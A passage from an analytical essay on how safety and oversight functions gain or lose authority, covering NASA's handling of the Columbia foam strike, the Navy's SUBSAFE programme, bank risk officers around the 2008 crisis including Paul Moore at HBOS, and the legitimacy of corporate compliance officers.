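Funding explains part of this, as the Board was not convinced that Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to operate the shuttle safely. But NASA decided how to divide its budget, and it could have paid its safety staff from headquarters without spending more.

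### The request for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Foam had often hit shuttles before, but according to a NASA case study (2013), nobody had ever seen such a large strike so late in the ascent. Cameras on the ground had no clear view of the damage.

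NASA's photo analysts found the strike the next day and asked for better images. The US military had telescopes and satellites that might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for the military's help.

- On the second day of the flight, the head of the photo analysts asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On the sixth day, a manager at United Space Alliance, the main contractor, asked the head of shuttle systems integration on behalf of his engineers.
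- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who jointly led the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his own department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

The head of systems integration phoned the military on the sixth day, only to ask what getting pictures would involve. On the seventh day, the manager at Kennedy asked the military to start planning for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked several managers, who said they had none, but never asked the engineers assessing the damage. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes.

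When Rocha's team heard that the answer was no, it took this as a refusal of its own request. A manager had told Rocha's co-leader that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When asked later what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before they could get them. The Board called this a reversal of the usual burden of proof, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe. Rocha wrote an e-mail describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

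Without pictures, the team used a computer model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because Crater had exaggerated damage in earlier tests. They concluded that the damage did not endanger the flight, but stressed their uncertainty. The short spoken summary given at Ham's meeting left out most of that uncertainty, and she described the problem as a matter of repairs after landing.

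The managers had reasons not to be concerned. A tile specialist they trusted expected only minor damage. Ham thought little could be done about the wing anyway, and turning the shuttle for the cameras would have interrupted the crew's experiments. When a manager asked the engineers who wanted pictures on 27 January, they also agreed that they had found no danger to the flight.

Earlier decisions also made the risk look smaller. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and managers had approved the next launch anyway. Ham now called the reasoning behind that approval "lousy", although she had attended the meeting and not challenged it. If managers had treated foam as a threat to Columbia, they would have had to reopen that decision and probably delay the next mission, whose launch preparations Ham was helping to manage. The Board found that by December 2002 no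 slack remained in the schedule for building the space station.

This is another case of normalization of deviance, although the inquiry does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. She testified before the Board, and a NASA history (2006) describes her influence on the Board's report.

The safety staff knew about the requests for pictures. Michael Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, raised them with a safety manager at Johnson, who replied that he had heard the strike was within NASA's previous experience. Card also spoke to Bryan O'Connor, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, who said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card approached the head of space flight, who agreed to accept military pictures only if taking them did not interfere with anything else, but none were taken.

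O'Connor had done more before the previous launch. At the review, the tank's managers said foam loss had never threatened a flight. Officials severely criticised that wording, and O'Connor asked for an assessment of the hazard. The officials insisted on calling foam an "accepted risk". The new wording was more honest, but the launch went ahead with the same tank design.

Ham's decision does not meet the standard for a considered refusal. She did not hear the case from the people making it, and nobody told them what evidence would have been enough. The engineers are partly to blame, because Rocha sent the request through his own department instead of the mission's chain of command. But safety staff attended both groups' meetings and could have connected them.

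Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew. The Board asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known about the damage early. By working around the clock, the agency could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin. NASA judged this rescue challenging but feasible, provided that preparations were flawless and the extent of the damage was known before the seventh day of the flight. NASA withdrew its request for pictures on that seventh day.

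### Who should own the rules

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind the Challenger accident. The board's main organisational recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

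This would give an advisory function line authority. A safety office that reviews the programme's decisions has to persuade the programme to change them, but an authority that owns the standards can refuse a waiver unless the programme manager persuades it to grant one. At the time of the accident, the shuttle had 4,222 components on its list of the most critical items, and 3,233 of them flew under waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

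Who decides what counts as an anomaly matters just as much. Managers had compared Columbia's foam strike with earlier ones and treated it as a largely familiar problem. An outside authority might also have become used to foam strikes, but it would not have been under pressure to meet a launch date.

### What the Navy did after Thresher

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when Columbia made its final flight. The work began in August 2002, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), and its first subject was SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme.

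The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), by the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described the programme to Congress. Nobody knows exactly what sank the submarine, but the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14 per cent substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

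SUBSAFE's only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the nuclear reactor. The Navy applies SUBSAFE requirements only to the structures and parts that matter for this purpose. This narrow scope limits the unnecessary requirements that give safety teams a bad name, and a shipyard worker can see why a hull valve needs more paperwork than a bunk.

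Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies a submarine on "objective quality evidence", which includes weld forms, test results, signatures and other records of what workers did. Without this evidence, Sullivan told Congress, the Navy cannot certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Reputation and a good history do not count. Whoever wants to take the submarine to sea must produce this evidence, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that there was a danger. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must document the repair in the same way.

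The Navy divides the decision among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to accept exceptions to them. The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the work. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two present, and any of the three can stop the process until they resolve a problem.

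Suppose a shipyard has replaced a valve and lost the record of its pressure test. The programme manager may be sure the valve is sound and have a crew waiting. The shipyard can repeat the test, or the technical authority can assess the risk and sign an exception. The manager cannot grant the exception alone, and the safety office does not have to prove that the valve leaks.

The offices are not fully separate. The safety office is part of the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certifies submarines after major maintenance, so its independence depends partly on the habits of senior officers. However, another directorate has final authority over the technical requirements.

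Auditors check samples of the work on each submarine before it goes to sea, and they examine the organisations that do the work, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. Everyone in the programme takes yearly training on the loss of Thresher. They watch a film about the submarine and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. New engineers therefore learn what the forms are for, even after years without an accident.

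The Navy's nuclear propulsion branch had also trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers.

The five facts recorded earlier for the GPT-4o update show how far apart the two organisations were.

| Fact to record | NASA, 1986 | NASA, 2003 | SUBSAFE, 2003 |
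|---|---|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | At Marshall and Kennedy, mostly to managers whose work it checked | Several chains, some of them inside the shuttle programme | A Navy directorate, separately from the programme manager |
| What it could stop | Nothing on the eve of launch, since it was absent | A launch, by withholding a signature; it did not press for the pictures | Certification for sea |
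| Who controlled its resources | Largely the human spaceflight programme | Largely the shuttle programme | The Navy; the Columbia inquiry judged it fairly immune to budget pressure |
| How colleagues described it | They did not mention it | No nickname on record; safety careers had lost prestige | Sullivan called safety "central to the culture", which is a leader's view |
| What happened to one specific warning | Engineers' fears about the cold never went to safety staff for review | The top safety official deferred to shuttle managers over the pictures | Auditors reported lax standards in the 1980s, and the Navy reviewed the whole programme |

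### What a record without losses can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, so the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine, though Sullivan said the programme would probably not have prevented Scorpion's loss.

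Submarines clearly became safer. If losses had continued at random at the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about thirteen submarines in those forty years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Submarine design, navigation and crew training also changed after 1915. Sullivan did not list the causes of the sixteen losses, and SUBSAFE could have prevented only those that involved flooding. If other improvements had already cut the rate to one loss every twenty years, the Navy would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of going forty years without a loss.

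The record also shows little about the programme's condition at a given moment. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, auditors found discrepancies in the work, and a group of senior experts reviewed the whole programme. They found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. An executive who looked only at the number of sinkings would have seen none of this. The Navy made its safety and quality office independent only in September 1985, so the office's independence cannot explain the first 22 years of the record.

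Rockets provide better statistical evidence because they fail more often. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body with its own engineers and laboratories, checks US Air Force launches independently of their cost and schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches Aerospace checked, against 14.6% for commercial ones. Air Force rockets may differ from commercial ones in other ways, but a fivefold gap is hard to dismiss. However, the Board chose its examples from organisations known for success, so they cannot show how often a similar structure fails.

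### Simulating an independent authority

NASA responded to the Board's recommendation by setting up an Independent Technical Authority. Its Chief Engineer held the authority and delegated decisions to senior specialists called technical warrant holders, a title taken from the Navy. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had advised the Board, and her colleagues examined the plan in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005).

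The researchers built a feedback model of the same kind as Repenning and Sterman's model of maintenance. Its variables included the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, managers' confidence after successful flights, safety funding, the number and skill of safety staff, and the quality of their analyses. It also included the authority's own effectiveness and credibility. They then ran the model 200 times with different assumptions about the authority, such as how much support and how many capable people it had.

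The runs fell into two patterns. In most runs, the authority quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. Its influence then slowly declined, because success convinced managers that the safety problem was solved and they moved resources elsewhere. The Navy had gone through something similar by the 1980s.

In the other pattern, the authority also made a promising start but soon lost influence, and serious incidents became frequent. Staffing and credibility determined which pattern occurred, because each affected the other. An authority with respected engineers produces good analyses and wins arguments, which attracts other good engineers. If the number of capable people falls too low, its analyses get worse, programme managers stop deferring to it, and its best staff have less reason to stay, which worsens the shortage.

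Leveson and her colleagues also looked for early signs of failure. Waivers piled up in the failing runs, but mostly after risk had begun to rise quickly. The number of problems awaiting investigation rose sooner, and a safety team could track it without waiting for an accident.

A simulation like this works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it cannot show that a real authority would behave in either way. It does identify a weakness in the idea that independence is enough. An authority with its own budget and the sole right to grant waivers can still fail because nobody whose judgement the engineers respect wants to work there.

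NASA soon changed the arrangement. Under Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, the agency moved technical authority to the engineering organisations at its centres. Rules issued in 2007 described separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, all outside the programmes' chain of command and funding, with a formal route for taking disagreements to more senior managers. The Board had wanted a single authority funded by headquarters. Engineers at the centres work closer to the programmes, so they are probably better informed but also easier to influence. David Woods, a safety researcher who advised the Board, thought a safety organisation needed to be involved and informed as well as independent.

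Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. BTW Media reports that an independent task group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. It also reports that the tank then shed another large piece of foam, which led to a second pause in flights. NASA also began routinely inspecting the heat shield in orbit on each mission, so engineers no longer had to prove they needed pictures.

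The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident before NASA retired it in 2011. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three, so NASA cannot tell from the flight record whether the new arrangement made the shuttle safer.

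## Risk managers in banks before and after the 2008 crisis

NASA flew too few shuttles to show whether a new safety structure worked. Banks are a better test because there are hundreds, they publish accounts every year, and they all went through the same crisis in 2008. Their equivalent of a safety team is the risk function, whose staff estimate how much the bank could lose, propose limits, and check that lenders and traders keep to them. Economists have compared banks that gave their risk managers high rank and pay with banks that did not. HBOS, a British bank that failed, was also the subject of a long public dispute over how it had treated a risk manager who objected.

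### Paul Moore at HBOS

Halifax, a mortgage lender, merged with the Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accountancy firm KPMG, worked at HBOS from 2002 to 2004 and became head of group regulatory risk. He reported to the finance director, according to a memo he later sent to Parliament, reprinted in *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009).

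Moore says he warned that HBOS's sales culture was too aggressive. *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, a Risk.net news report, quotes his claim that the bank was "going too fast" and putting both its customers and financial stability at risk. Years later he told a parliamentary commission that colleagues who checked other people's work at HBOS met "threatening and unpleasant" behaviour. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* adds that he objected to the reporting lines. Concerns went up to executives responsible for growth, who had reason to discount a warning that would slow it.

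Moore said that chief executive James Crosby fired him in November 2004, after Moore had presented his research to the audit committee and the board. Crosby said that a restructuring had made the post redundant. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible because the regulator required every bank to have someone in his role. His argument is not conclusive, since a bank can move a required duty into a different post. But HBOS did appoint a successor, whom Moore thought too inexperienced. A restructuring could explain why the job changed, but it explains less well why Moore did not get the new one.

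KPMG, which was also HBOS's auditor, reviewed Moore's allegations and reported in April 2005 that it had no evidence he had lost his post for "performing his job too well". domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009) reports that HBOS's chairman, Lord Stevenson, hired KPMG for the review, and that HBOS later paid the firm more than £11 million a year in fees. According to Risk.net's report, however, the regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), commissioned it. Both could be true if the FSA asked for a review and left the bank to arrange it. Stevenson told MPs that KPMG's report was "independent", and the FSA denied having relied on it too heavily.

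Even if KPMG was right about why Moore left, that did not settle whether HBOS was growing too fast or listening to its risk staff. The FSA had its own evidence on the second question. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, it had known of weaknesses in the bank's risk management since the end of 2002, and a review by another accountancy firm, PwC, had confirmed them. In December 2004, a month after Moore's dismissal, the FSA found improvements but concluded that the group risk function still had too little influence over the business. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reports that the FSA wrote to the bank again in June 2006 to say that its growth strategy posed risks to the whole group. The FSA's agreement with Moore about the risk function is substantial support for his account because the regulator, unlike Moore, had no grievance.

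HBOS needed a government rescue in 2008, and Lloyds took it over. In April 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, reported on the failure in *An accident waiting to happen*. The Commission found that the group risk function had low status compared with the lending divisions. Its successive directors had little experience of risk work and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a lending division next has good reason not to make enemies there, much as Dalton's factory specialists needed the goodwill of the managers they advised. The Commission called the board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted in the Corporate Law and Governance blog, 2013).

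HBOS's failure had causes beyond its decision to ignore Moore. UK Parliament's announcement of the report (2013) gives the Commission's estimate that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent whatever had happened to its funding. A less aggressive sales culture in the branches would not have prevented bad loans to property developers, but Moore's more general advice to slow down might have if the bank had applied it to every division.

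### Measuring the standing of a risk function

HBOS had a weak risk function and failed, but we can't tell from one bank whether weak risk functions and failure usually go together. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked for the pattern in 72 American bank holding companies, the parent firms of banks. These were the publicly listed firms among the 100 largest, and they held 78% of US banking system assets at the end of 2007.

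The two economists went through the firms' annual reports and regulatory filings by hand and built a Risk Management Index for each firm from 1994 to 2009. A firm scores higher if it has a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole firm. It scores higher still if that officer is among its best-paid executives and earns nearly as much as the chief executive. The index also covers the board's risk committee, including its members' experience in finance and how often it meets. These all measure the risk team's standing in the firm, so a team with poor models and a well-paid boss would still score well.

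Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a firm's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. If the shares fell by an average of 4% on those days, the firm's tail risk for the year was 4%.

Firms with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, a higher return on assets and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

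Banks with strong risk functions could take less risk even if their risk managers achieved nothing. A bank might avoid dangerous loans and give its risk officer a senior title simply because it is cautious, which Ellul and Yerramilli call the business model channel. They also describe a hedging channel, in which a bank that plans to take large risks hires strong risk managers to control them. This would make strong risk functions look less useful than they are.

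They found signs of both. Firms with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility had higher scores, as the hedging channel predicts. If banks choose their risk managers to suit their risks, those that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 should also have strengthened their risk functions most afterwards. Scores did rise across the industry after 1999, but no faster at the firms with the highest tail risk in 1998, which had lower scores than other firms through to 2009. Some banks apparently have a culture that produces both large risks and weak risk managers, and that persists after a bad year.

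To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture but not of changes in a firm's attitude to risk. A board that has just had a fright might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest loans in the same year, and the promotion would then seem to have caused the drop in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried two other methods. One, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of the variation in the index that comes from something with no direct effect on risk, and the other allows for a firm's past risk affecting its present index. Both suggested that changes in attitude could not explain the whole association. They still consider it very difficult to separate the two explanations and think that both matter in practice.

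Keys and colleagues (2009), whom Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found a similar pattern in mortgage lending. They measured a risk manager's power by his or her share of the total pay of the firm's five best-paid executives. Where that share was larger, borrowers defaulted less often on the mortgages the lender had issued. Defaults depend more directly on lending decisions than share prices do, and stock market sentiment is less likely to explain them. But a lender's general caution could again have led to both the risk manager's larger share of pay and the lower default rate.

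Investors seem to have placed no value on strong risk functions until the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli found that firms whose risk functions scored higher on their index had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but they found no such association in normal years. A chief executive who looked at the share price in 2005 would have seen no reward for promoting the risk officer. Return on assets would have been a better guide, because it was higher at firms with stronger risk functions even in normal years, although the gap widened in the crisis.

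### Reporting to the board

Moore's complaint was about his reporting line. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether a risk officer's reporting line matters, using a sample of up to 372 US banks. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had smaller share-price losses and higher returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

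The usual measures of good governance, such as board size, the independence of directors and the chief executive's shareholding, mostly had no significant relationship with a bank's performance in the crisis, or were associated with worse performance. An independent board may be only as cautious as the shareholders it represents, and before 2007 many shareholders wanted growth.

A board that wants to hear from its risk officer without going through the chief executive was probably already worried about risk, so the business model problem arises here too. This study covers a single crisis and cannot compare a bank with itself across good and bad years, which makes the problem harder to deal with. Access to the board also helps little if the board does not want to listen. Moore reported to the finance director, but he presented his research to the HBOS board.

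### When the risk officer wants more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) gives a reason to doubt these studies' assumption that a powerful risk officer will restrain people. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers. The banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a group of borrowers repay their mortgages.) According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the study covered the 157 largest US banks, and those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

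Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. The first is how the officers understood their job. Suppose a bank's limits allow it to lose $100 million in a bad year, and its current business could lose $60 million. A cautious risk officer would treat the other $40 million as a safety margin, but many of the new officers saw it as unused capacity. They aimed for the highest return at a permitted level of risk, and derivatives were a convenient way to bring the bank up to its limit. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that chief risk officers had "rebranded themselves", in the belief that a margin for error did nothing for shareholders.

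Helping the bank earn more was an effective way for risk officers to win what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, because it meant they were no longer overhead, but it also removed much of the reason for having them.

The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel free to be less careful after doing something responsible. Once a bank had appointed an expert to manage risk, other managers may have worried less about it. If so, a weak risk function could be worse than none, because managers would feel safer even though it did little to limit the risks they took.

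Risk officers thought of their job in different ways. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes's study of risk officers at fifteen banks, distinguishes strategic controllers, who build risk measurements into how the bank judges its businesses, from strategic advisers, who rely more on experience and judgement. Strategic controllers are better placed to push a bank up to its limits.

Part of the conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli comes from differences in what the studies measured. Pernell and colleagues studied the effect of having a chief risk officer at all, whereas the index depends heavily on how senior and well paid the officer was. A bank could satisfy its regulator with a junior appointment, and Ellul and Yerramilli considered it a real possibility that banks were doing so. The studies also used different outcomes. Some derivatives reduce a bank's losses, so large holdings are a less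 direct sign of danger than a collapse in the share price.

But they disagree about cause. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that firms with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions, and inferred that risky firms hire stronger risk managers. Pernell and colleagues think the risk managers encouraged the use of derivatives. Both could have happened at the same bank. On the evidence so far, giving risk managers seniority and direct access to the board probably helps, but the appointment of a chief risk officer is by itself a poor indicator of safety.

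### The group whose tools managers used

Nearly all large banks now have a risk function. In Teneo's *UK Financial Services Chief Risk Officer Survey 2026* (2026), nearly three-quarters of chief risk officers also ran compliance, and 73% said that the size, capability and capacity of their function met the firm's needs, though their colleagues may disagree. In 2024 Lloyds, which had taken over HBOS, announced 150 job cuts in risk management amid complaints that the division had become a "blocker".

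*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two British banks for five years and finds that formal position leaves much of their influence unexplained. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a shorter account for managers, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had equal influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

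The researchers attribute much of the difference to toolmaking, meaning how risk managers adopt, use and rework tools such as reports and templates. Saxon's group looked inside and outside the bank for problems a risk manager might have useful advice on, then built a tool for each, including a quarterly risk report. *Do they look to you?* (2013), a summary of the researchers' article, describes how business managers discussed draft templates with their senior staff, sent back comments, and could see their changes in the final version.

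The risk group also made the results easy to read. Complex models produced the figures in one quarterly report, but its first three or four pages showed the bank's risks as traffic lights, so a board member could ask why a light was red without understanding the model. Risk managers sat down with directors and business managers to work through the tools.

A tool like this affects decisions when no risk manager is present. Suppose a lending manager has to complete a template before proposing a new type of loan. A question in the template makes her consider what would happen if house prices fell, while the proposal is still easy to change. If a reviewer first raised that question a week before launch, she would see the reviewer as an obstacle. She may also accept the template more readily because her own department helped to write it.

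Such tools can also become clutter, as they did for the mine workers who filled in 8,000 risk cards in a month with almost no effect on what they did. Saxon's tools had the advantage that managers had helped to design them and someone senior read the results.

Influence of this kind takes a long time to build, so a risk officer who expects to spend two years in the post has little reason to start. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes related research on a risk manager at an unnamed British bank who began as a "box-ticker" and gained influence over about a decade. She once distributed 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as the view of the whole bank. She later introduced an early warning system and scenario planning, in which managers work through what they would do if conditions changed.

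Anglo's risk managers had some but not all of the same skills. Mikes's *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, which draws on two case studies and 53 interviews, describes how risk staff in banks expand or limit what they treat as their job. Limiting it has advantages, since specialists who stay with the risks they can measure do not have to bargain over their methods, and other people find their figures hard to dispute. But because Anglo's risk managers kept to those risks, the rest of the bank rarely consulted them on anything else.

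Saxon's group left technical detail off the pages most people read and shared authorship of its tools with other managers, but it kept control of the design. It needed that control because the managers who commented on the templates were the people whose risks the templates recorded. If a lending division suggests that a group of loans should be marked red when 10% of borrowers fall behind instead of 5%, it may know its customers better than the risk group does, or it may want to avoid a bad report that quarter. A risk group that accepted every such suggestion would be popular, but its reports would understate the risks. Hall, Mikes and Millo studied influence rather than losses, so the greater influence of Saxon's group does not mean that Saxon made fewer bad loans.

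## Compliance officers and laboratory safety staff

Saxon's risk managers gained influence with tools that other managers found useful. Compliance officers and laboratory safety staff have a harder time, since much of their job is to ask people to follow rules that slow them down. Most research on their standing with colleagues relies on interviews with the officers, but for one study of two safety groups at an American university, the researcher spent about two years watching them work.

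### Hired to reassure outsiders

After the corporate scandals of the 1980s and 1990s, changes in the law led many large American companies to appoint ethics and compliance officers. Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, interviewed 40 of them and found that, although most firms had hired the officers to help restore legitimacy with outsiders, the officers struggled to win legitimacy with employees. A regulator may be satisfied that the post exists, but employees have to deal with the officer, who asks them to take time for training.

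The university news report *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) quotes den Nieuwenboer, who says the job is hard to defend because "nothing happens" when an officer does it well. Business leaders also tend to assume that they "don't hire crooks", and managers who believe this see ethics training as either a waste of time or an insult to honest people. Den Nieuwenboer replied that ethical lapses are often hard to recognise. Employees at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo apparently cut corners because they were under pressure to meet performance standards.

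The job makes it easy for colleagues to see compliance officers as both overhead and zealots. *The "Right Way"* (2016), which draws on field research in the compliance industry, describes officers as the "moral compass" of firms whose managers may regard ethics as a cost.

Treviño and her colleagues call officers' tactics for winning acceptance "legitimacy work". Some officers avoid the word "ethics", which they call the "e-word", and talk about integrity or business principles instead. Others report how many employees they have trained or how many people have called the ethics hotline.

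These tactics have drawbacks. An officer who never mentions ethics may get a friendlier hearing for the anti-bribery rules, but will find it harder to object to a practice that is legal, profitable and unfair to customers. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out that the hotline figures are also ambiguous. If calls double in a year, employees may trust the hotline more, or there may be more misconduct to report.

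Treviño and colleagues also found that some conditions inside a firm make acceptance easier, and they urged companies to provide them. Later interviews suggest that managers' behaviour is one of the most important of these conditions. Kuiper (2025) interviewed 21 Dutch compliance officers for *There Is No Quick Fix*, 17 of whom said that leaders and role models affect whether employees follow the rules. Three stressed middle managers as well as top executives, because middle managers are the ones most employees deal with.

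Hernández-Cuadra (2024), in *Ethics and Compliance Programs in a Changing Business Paradigm*, gives an example of what happens without that support. She worked in compliance for almost twenty years before interviewing 20 Spanish officers about the obstacles they faced. She recalls personal assistants completing the compulsory online ethics training for senior executives. Employees noticed that the rules did not apply equally, and some felt that the programme existed to protect top managers at their expense. This damages what researchers call relational legitimacy, which depends on whether people feel that a programme treats them fairly and with respect. An officer can do little about this alone, because she usually can't make the chief executive take the course.

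### How both sides come to feel accused

Compliance officers and their coworkers can each make the other feel judged, which den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues (2025) call a "dual threat" in *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*. Officers impose ethical expectations on coworkers, who see the officers as threatening, and the officers feel threatened in return. Kuiper explains that the officers feel their own morality is under scrutiny.

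Suppose a compliance officer asks a salesman why he took a client to such an expensive dinner. He thinks she is questioning his honesty and asks whether she has ever let a supplier buy her lunch. To avoid looking like a hypocrite, she starts turning down invitations and stops making small exceptions to the rules. Her colleagues see someone who never relaxes and conclude that she disapproves of them. They may overestimate her disapproval, as the meat-eaters overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them.

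This is probably one way a conscientious officer gets a reputation as a zealot, even if her views aren't extreme and both sides behave reasonably. Such a reputation can also make her a less effective example. Kuiper cites research suggesting that people find leaders less attractive as role models if they seem excessively ethical.

den Nieuwenboer and colleagues found that the tension pulls officers towards either a personalised or an impersonalised approach. In the case of the dinner, the officer could say that she is worried the salesman will get into trouble, or she could quote the policy and its spending limit. The personal approach might build trust, but it can also sound like a comment on his character. Quoting the policy is less likely to offend him, but makes her seem like one more bureaucrat. An officer who tries to avoid looking like a zealot may therefore end up looking like overhead.

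Officers also have tactics for reducing the threat, such as sharing responsibility for ethical decisions. If sales managers set the spending limit on client dinners, the compliance officer is no longer the only person who seems to disapprove of expensive ones.

The two papers may not be independent evidence, because both may be based on the same interviews. The research teams overlap, and den Nieuwenboer's CV (2022) lists what appears to be an earlier draft of the dual-threat paper, also based on interviews with 40 officers.

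### When employees think the programme is for show

Officers in these studies at least hoped to change what their colleagues did. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm in the American life insurance business where deceptive selling was widespread. The firm's compliance programme was a façade, decoupled from its daily work.

They attribute the harm to what employees believed about the programme. It helped the firm look respectable to outsiders, but employees did not see it as legitimate, so misconduct could become institutionalised, meaning that people treated it as the normal way to work.

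An invented example shows how this could happen. In his first week, a new insurance agent signs a code of conduct and takes a course on honest selling. In his second week, he accompanies the office's best seller, who tells a customer that a life insurance policy is a savings plan. The seller's manager congratulates her on the sale. The agent concludes that the course was meant to satisfy the regulator. When he starts selling policies the same way, he doesn't think he is breaking a rule anyone takes seriously, and a year later he is teaching the method to someone else. If a compliance officer objects, he assumes she is objecting because her job requires it.

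NASA's engineers came to accept scorched O-rings while following the agency's procedures, whereas the insurance agents could ignore their firm's procedures because those rules had lost their authority. A firm with no compliance programme might also have had dishonest agents, but these agents learned from their firm's programme that its rules were for show.

People who think of themselves as honest usually need an excuse before they do something dishonest. *The Criminalization of Compliance*, a law review article, argues that such rationalisations are a key step towards corporate crime, and that compliance programmes modelled on criminal law encourage them by bringing into the firm many of the features that make criminal law seem illegitimate. If so, a firm that treats its employees as suspects could cause some of the misconduct it wants to prevent. The article makes a legal argument and does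 not test actual programmes.

NYU's commentary *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?* describes how an excuse can spread when supervision is weak, as influential employees pass on their interpretation of the rules to the people around them. It cites research that found unlawful behaviour spreads among companies in the same metropolitan area, even those in unrelated businesses.

MacLean and Behnam used their case to build a theory, so it shows that the process is plausible but not how common it is. The deceptive selling may also have caused the loss of belief in the compliance programme, rather than the reverse, since employees who see such selling everywhere have good reason to stop believing in the programme.

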